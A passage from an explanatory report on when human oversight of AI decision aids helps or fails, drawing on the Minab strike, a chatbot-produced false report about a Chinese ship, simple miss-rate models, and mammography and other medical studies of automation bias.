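| Iranian state media, in Cohen's report | 182 | 168 |

Sources give 168 both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* repeats a claim that the strike killed 168 schoolgirls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. By any of these counts, one wrong database entry caused well over 100 deaths.

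A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike the same day on Lamerd, which killed 22 people. It said that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The White House rejected the findings. The mission is not a court, and its conclusion concerns the duties of the US rather than the reliability of its software.

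The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October 2026, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the Pentagon would not publish the report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. Congress is considering a law that would require the Pentagon to hand it over.

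The delay may itself put people at risk. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the US was still attacking Iran. They said it also had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. Officers who can't read the Minab findings may repeat the mistake, whereas airlines can correct a dangerous procedure because investigators publish what went wrong.

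### The false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the Iran war, people caught the mistake in time. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false report circulated in the spring that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

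According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The second step may have been as dangerous as the first, because a commander reading the report had no obvious sign that its main claim had come from a chatbot.

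The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that military aircraft were already flying and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely at a report on the ship's cargo. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they stopped the operation. Nobody died. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war", although China might well have responded to a boarding with a protest rather than force.

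The officials succeeded because they went back to the evidence instead of judging how convincing the report was. They also had time, since a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes hours to prepare. At Minab, anyone who had looked at a recent image could have made a similar check, but there were more than 1,000 targets that day, while the officials had only one ship to check.

The incident is weak evidence that human oversight works well. The analyst, who was best placed to check the chatbot's answer, missed the error, and so did the commanders who first acted on the report. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached them. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them. Like Petrov's decision,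 the incident became known because someone stopped in time, and nobody has published a count of the false reports that got through.

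## The conditions that reverse the answer

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had the authority to stop it and enough time to check the machine's output. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how conditions like these can determine whether a team saves lives or causes more deaths.

Suppose that a person working alone misses 10% of dangerous cases, such as cancers on scans. A machine misses 5%, and the person acts on every correct warning it gives. The team then misses a case only if both members do:

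*team's miss rate = machine's miss rate × chance that the person also misses those cases*

| Situation | Machine misses | Person also misses | Team misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, unrelated errors | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Familiar conditions, person always defers | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, person nearly always defers | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

In the first two situations, the team does better than the person alone. In the third, it does worse.

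### Where the balance tips

The tipping point is where the team misses exactly as many cases as the person would alone. For a machine that misses 15%:

*15% × tipping point = 10%, so the tipping point = 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%*

Suppose a person working alone misses 10% of cases and a machine misses 15%. The team does worse than the person alone if the person also misses more than two-thirds of the cases the machine misses. If the machine misses only 5%, a lazy supervisor can reduce the benefit of the team but can't push its miss rate above the person's own, because the team misses at most 5% even when the supervisor catches none of the machine's misses.

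The comparison has to use the same conditions for the person alone and the team. If unfamiliar conditions also confused people, so that a person alone missed 20%, the team's 13.5% would again be an improvement.

Real people can fall on either side of 67%. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 55%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The comparison with 67% is only rough, because the experiment measured wrong ratings rather than missed cancers.

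The model overstates the team's performance because it assumes that people act on every correct warning. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), a study of software for reading mammograms, uses a fuller version that includes cases in which the machine is right and the person still gets it wrong. If the person ignores one in 20 correct warnings, the team misses another 4.25% of cases (85% × 5%), and the tipping point for deference falls from 67% to 38%.

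*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven medical studies, and its data can be used to try the fuller version. In one study, 21 doctors diagnosed growths in the colon from 504 video clips, first alone and then with a real AI tool. The doctors were wrong 23% of the time alone, and the AI was wrong 27% of the time. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors still made mistakes in about 5% of the cases that it got right. This puts the tipping point at 71%, meaning the team would do worse than the doctors alone if the doctors were wrong in more than 71% of the cases that the AI got wrong. They were wrong in 58% of those cases, so the team made mistakes in 20% of all cases, fewer than the doctors alone, even though the AI was less accurate than they were. These figures cover all mistakes, including false alarms.

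### Harm from false alarms

Acting on a false alarm can also kill, so a lower miss rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths:

*net lives saved = misses prevented × chance that a miss kills − extra false alarms acted on × chance that acting kills*

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a condition that kills them if doctors miss it. A doctor working alone misses ten of them, while a doctor who always defers to a machine that misses 5% of cases misses five, which saves five lives. If the machine also leads to 500 unnecessary operations, and one in 100 of those kills the patient, the operations cancel that gain. If the doctor's and the machine's errors are unrelated, the team saves 9.5 lives, and it would take 950 such operations to cancel the gain.

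The chance that acting on an alarm will kill someone varies widely between tasks. A woman called back for a second scan after a false alarm on a mammogram usually loses some time and sleep. A Patriot missile crew that acts on a false alarm may shoot down an aircraft, so missile teams need a far lower false alarm rate than teams that read mammograms.

### Reliability in the actual setting

A machine's miss rate depends on which cases it sees. Strigini and colleagues show this with invented figures for "easy" and "difficult" cancers:

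| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, when the machine misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, when the machine detects | 14% | 40% |
| Team misses | 14% | 61% |

In a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, the team misses 23.5% of all cancers. In a clinic where only 10% are difficult, it misses 18.9%. The trial therefore overstates the miss rate for this clinic, but it would understate the rate for a clinic where more than 20% of the cancers are difficult.

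The example also shows that designers can improve the machine on cancers where the team gains little. Cutting the machine's misses tenfold on easy cancers, which are nine-tenths of the clinic's cases, lowers the team's miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, the team would still miss the cancers that readers dismiss after the machine marks them.

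An organisation can test for this by running the machine silently, on real cases but without anyone acting on its output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist. But before any patient's treatment depended on the software, the researchers ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, and the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold at which it flags a scan.

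### Errors that person and machine share

Person and machine can miss the same cases even if the person never defers, simply because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that they make the same average numbers of mistakes as in the first model, but most of them on difficult cases:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Person misses | Machine misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
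| Difficult | 10% | 55% | 32% | 17.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5% | 1.85% |

The team now misses nearly four times as many cases as the 0.5% one would get by multiplying the averages. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for the general case, in which *p* and *m* are the miss rates of person and machine:

*chance that both miss = p × m + correlation × √(p(1 − p) × m(1 − m))*

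A correlation of 0 means unrelated errors. The table corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2, which many people would call weak.

Guo and colleagues also argue that above a certain correlation, no rule for combining two answers by confidence can beat the better member. They tested this on image labelling, and their simple formula for the threshold holds only for members that do little better than chance, so a hospital can't use it as a safety limit.

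Optimistic estimates often leave out the correlation between human and AI errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI can make a team much safer if its errors are only weakly correlated with people's, and gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 6% of hazards. With a correlation of 0.2, they would miss nearly 10%, about half of what the researcher misses alone. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume unrelated errors and that this assumption is most plausible for easy cases, but most misses happen in difficult ones.

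The colon study shows how large the overlap can be. Before seeing the AI's answers, the doctors were wrong on 14% of the clips the AI got right and 48% of those it got wrong. Of the mistakes they ended up sharing with the AI, they had already made about two-thirds alone, so teaching them to trust the AI less would have prevented at most the other third. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* similarly warns that blaming "over-reliance" can lead to training that misses the real causes.

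### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An obvious remedy for mistakes that do come from deference is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this and similar measures "cognitive forcing". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people found the most effective versions frustrating, and staff may try to avoid a measure they dislike.

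It failed in a recent medical test. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. About 38% were final-year medical students, and the rest were doctors. Half of them saw the AI's answer first, and half had to record their own judgment before seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it steadily worse:

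| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants correct, with AI | 81% | 58% |

Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with 24 people in each group this gap could be chance. The initial judgments of those who judged first were no less accurate than before, so they must have been abandoning correct answers.

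Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. A real fault would probably be less extreme, so it might do less damage but would be even harder to notice.

Cognitive forcing has failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

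A person who judges first can still revise that judgment after seeing the machine's opinion. A stricter arrangement prevents this. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, a panel of senior radiologists looked again. The AI could therefore prompt a second look at a mammogram but couldn't lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, also didn't see the AI's results, and that two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading.

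### Sending people only some of the cases

Most hospitals can't afford to have several people read every scan, so some use AI to decide where people should look. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. The software labelled 57% of the scans "normal". It also checked for missed cancers. If a radiologist concluded that a scan showed nothing suspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert then appeared, prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

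| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, about one for every 11 alerts. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

The "normal" label may also have made radiologists less watchful. Among scans with that label, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when either radiologist used the AI, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. If the rate had been 2.3 with the AI too, they would have found about 16 more cancers. The difference could be due to chance, or to which scans they chose to read with the AI. Even if radiologists did miss cancers because they trusted the label, the loss was much smaller than the gain from the alerts.

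Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each scan whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed every difference between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. The study measured cancers found rather than deaths.

A Spanish trial went further and left the low-risk scans entirely to the software. In the model's terms, the person's chance of missing a cancer in those scans rises to 100%, so the result depends on the machine missing very few. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares screening with and without AI in the same 31,301 women. With AI, the radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 15%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

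The rule for deciding uncertain cases also matters. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a study of past scans from 35,709 patients, compared several rules, such as letting the AI decide uncertain cases alone. Accuracy rose from 83% for radiologists alone to 88% when uncertain cases were decided using both the radiologist's and the AI's findings, on a scale where 50% is guessing. But no such rule helps when the machine is confidently wrong, because it doesn't flag those cases as uncertain.

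### Time to check

People defer to a machine more when its advice is hard to check, according to the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations from the machine can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, because a fluent reason for a mistake is still persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A mark on a scan that shows a doctor where to look may meet this condition, while a page of text about why the patient probably has a clot may not.

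Showing the machine's uncertainty has similar limits. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI that displayed its confidence. Seeing its confidence helped people trust the AI more when it was likely to be right, but the team's decisions did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people may have known too little that the AI didn't. In the model's terms, people could see when to look harder, but when they did, they missed the same cases as the AI.

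A driver supervising a car has the least time of all to catch a mistake, and can't catch one while looking at a phone. Carmakers therefore monitor drivers' hands or eyes and sound a warning when a driver stops paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen these warnings through a software update. Four months later, after 20 crashes involving updated cars, the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Those crashes show that the warnings don't always work, but not how many crashes the warnings prevented.

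### Retained skill

If a person's skill fades so that they miss 20% of cases alone instead of 10%, the team's miss rate rises only from 0.5% to 1%, provided the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated. That rise is hard to notice at work, but when the machine breaks down, the person works alone and misses 20% of cases.

The machine is still needed when people stay skilled. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists' results on subtle cases improved by 43 percentage points when they used AI to help detect collapsed lungs.

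Regular practice without the machine, the usual remedy for fading skills, may not help if people practise the wrong ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, although some were rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A hospital that wants its doctors to stay competent should therefore have them make whole diagnoses without AI, not just practise handling the equipment.

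Judging first might still be worthwhile, even though it failed to protect the people in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill but would take extra time, though they didn't test this.

### Authority to refuse

Noticing a mistake saves lives only if the person who notices it can stop the action. At Minab, commanders bypassed warnings, which therefore had no effect. Suppose that a machine misses 15% of cases and a supervisor notices half of those misses. The team misses 7.5% of cases if colleagues always act on the supervisor's objections, but 13.5% if they overrule four out of five. That is the same rate as if the supervisor had noticed only one in ten of the machine's misses and colleagues had acted on every objection.

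The PRAIM radiologists were free to reject alerts, and rejected about half of those they saw. This kept recalls down, but some of the rejected alerts may have marked real cancers.

People can be more likely to overrule a machine's mistake than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms from 220 women, after either an AI or another radiologist had given the first. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist. Part of the reason may be that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, since the researchers hid the first reader's identity in some cases. Starting with the AI still led to more recalls, an estimated 20.8% of women compared with 16.8% when a radiologist went first.

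Experiments like this don't reproduce the pressure on a junior officer who wants to halt a general's operation. An organisation can give someone the formal right to halt an operation and still punish them for using it.

### More checking or more volume

A machine that saves time lets an organisation either check more carefully or handle more cases. Suppose a team with the 15% machine has 1,000 dangerous cases a month. If staff use the saved time to check carefully and catch half of the machine's misses, the team misses 75 cases. If managers instead triple the workload and hurried staff catch only one in ten of the machine's misses, the team misses 405 of 3,000 dangerous cases.

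A team that handles more cases may still save more lives if the extra cases are patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, but not if they are needless air strikes.

The radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. That is desirable if the label is usually right, because it moves attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial also saved much reading time. Neither result shows how a health service under pressure would use that time after the study ended.

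### What an organisation can check, and when

Some of these conditions are visible before a machine enters service, while others develop only as people get used to it:

| Condition | Before deployment | Only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in the setting | Run the machine silently on local cases | New equipment or different patients |
| Shared errors | Compare both members' mistakes on the same past cases | Mistakes on kinds of case that nobody collected |
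| Time to check | Time staff under a realistic workload | Growing complacency |
| Skill | Test staff without the machine | Skill lost over months or years |
| Authority to refuse | Rehearse a refusal | Whether senior staff respect one under pressure |
| Saved time | Set a limit on volume | Whether managers keep to it |

Engineers have methods for finding a team's weak points in advance. Larwood and colleagues propose drawing every step at which the person and the machine exchange information, listing how each exchange could fail, and tracing the consequences. In their air traffic example, a recommendation that takes too long to understand might lead the controller either to ignore the software or to follow it blindly, and these two responses need different remedies.

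*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) goes further by calculating a lower and an upper limit for the chance of failure, based on links between possible faults in an industrial AI system and human factors such as fatigue, training and time pressure. Many of the inputs are expert estimates, so the result can show which weakness matters most, but nobody should rely on it to conclude that an accident is, say, a one-in-a-million event.

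People using a machine can't easily tell if it gets worse after deployment. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are so rare in screening that a reader may never see enough of the machine's misses to notice a change in their rate. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are more likely to detect a decline because they can look at thousands of cases together.

A hospital might need 100 confirmed cancers to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 15%. It would expect five misses at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. At six cancers per 1,000 women, reaching 100 would take about 17,000 screenings, and some of the missed cancers would not be discovered for years.

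Hospitals can get a faster warning by tracking measures that don't require knowing who has cancer, such as the share of scans the machine flags. If that share halves in a week, something has probably changed in the software, the scanners or the patients. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the machine's advice. A radiologist who starts to agree with the machine every time may have stopped checking its advice, or the machine may have improved. Testing that radiologist with known machine errors would show which.
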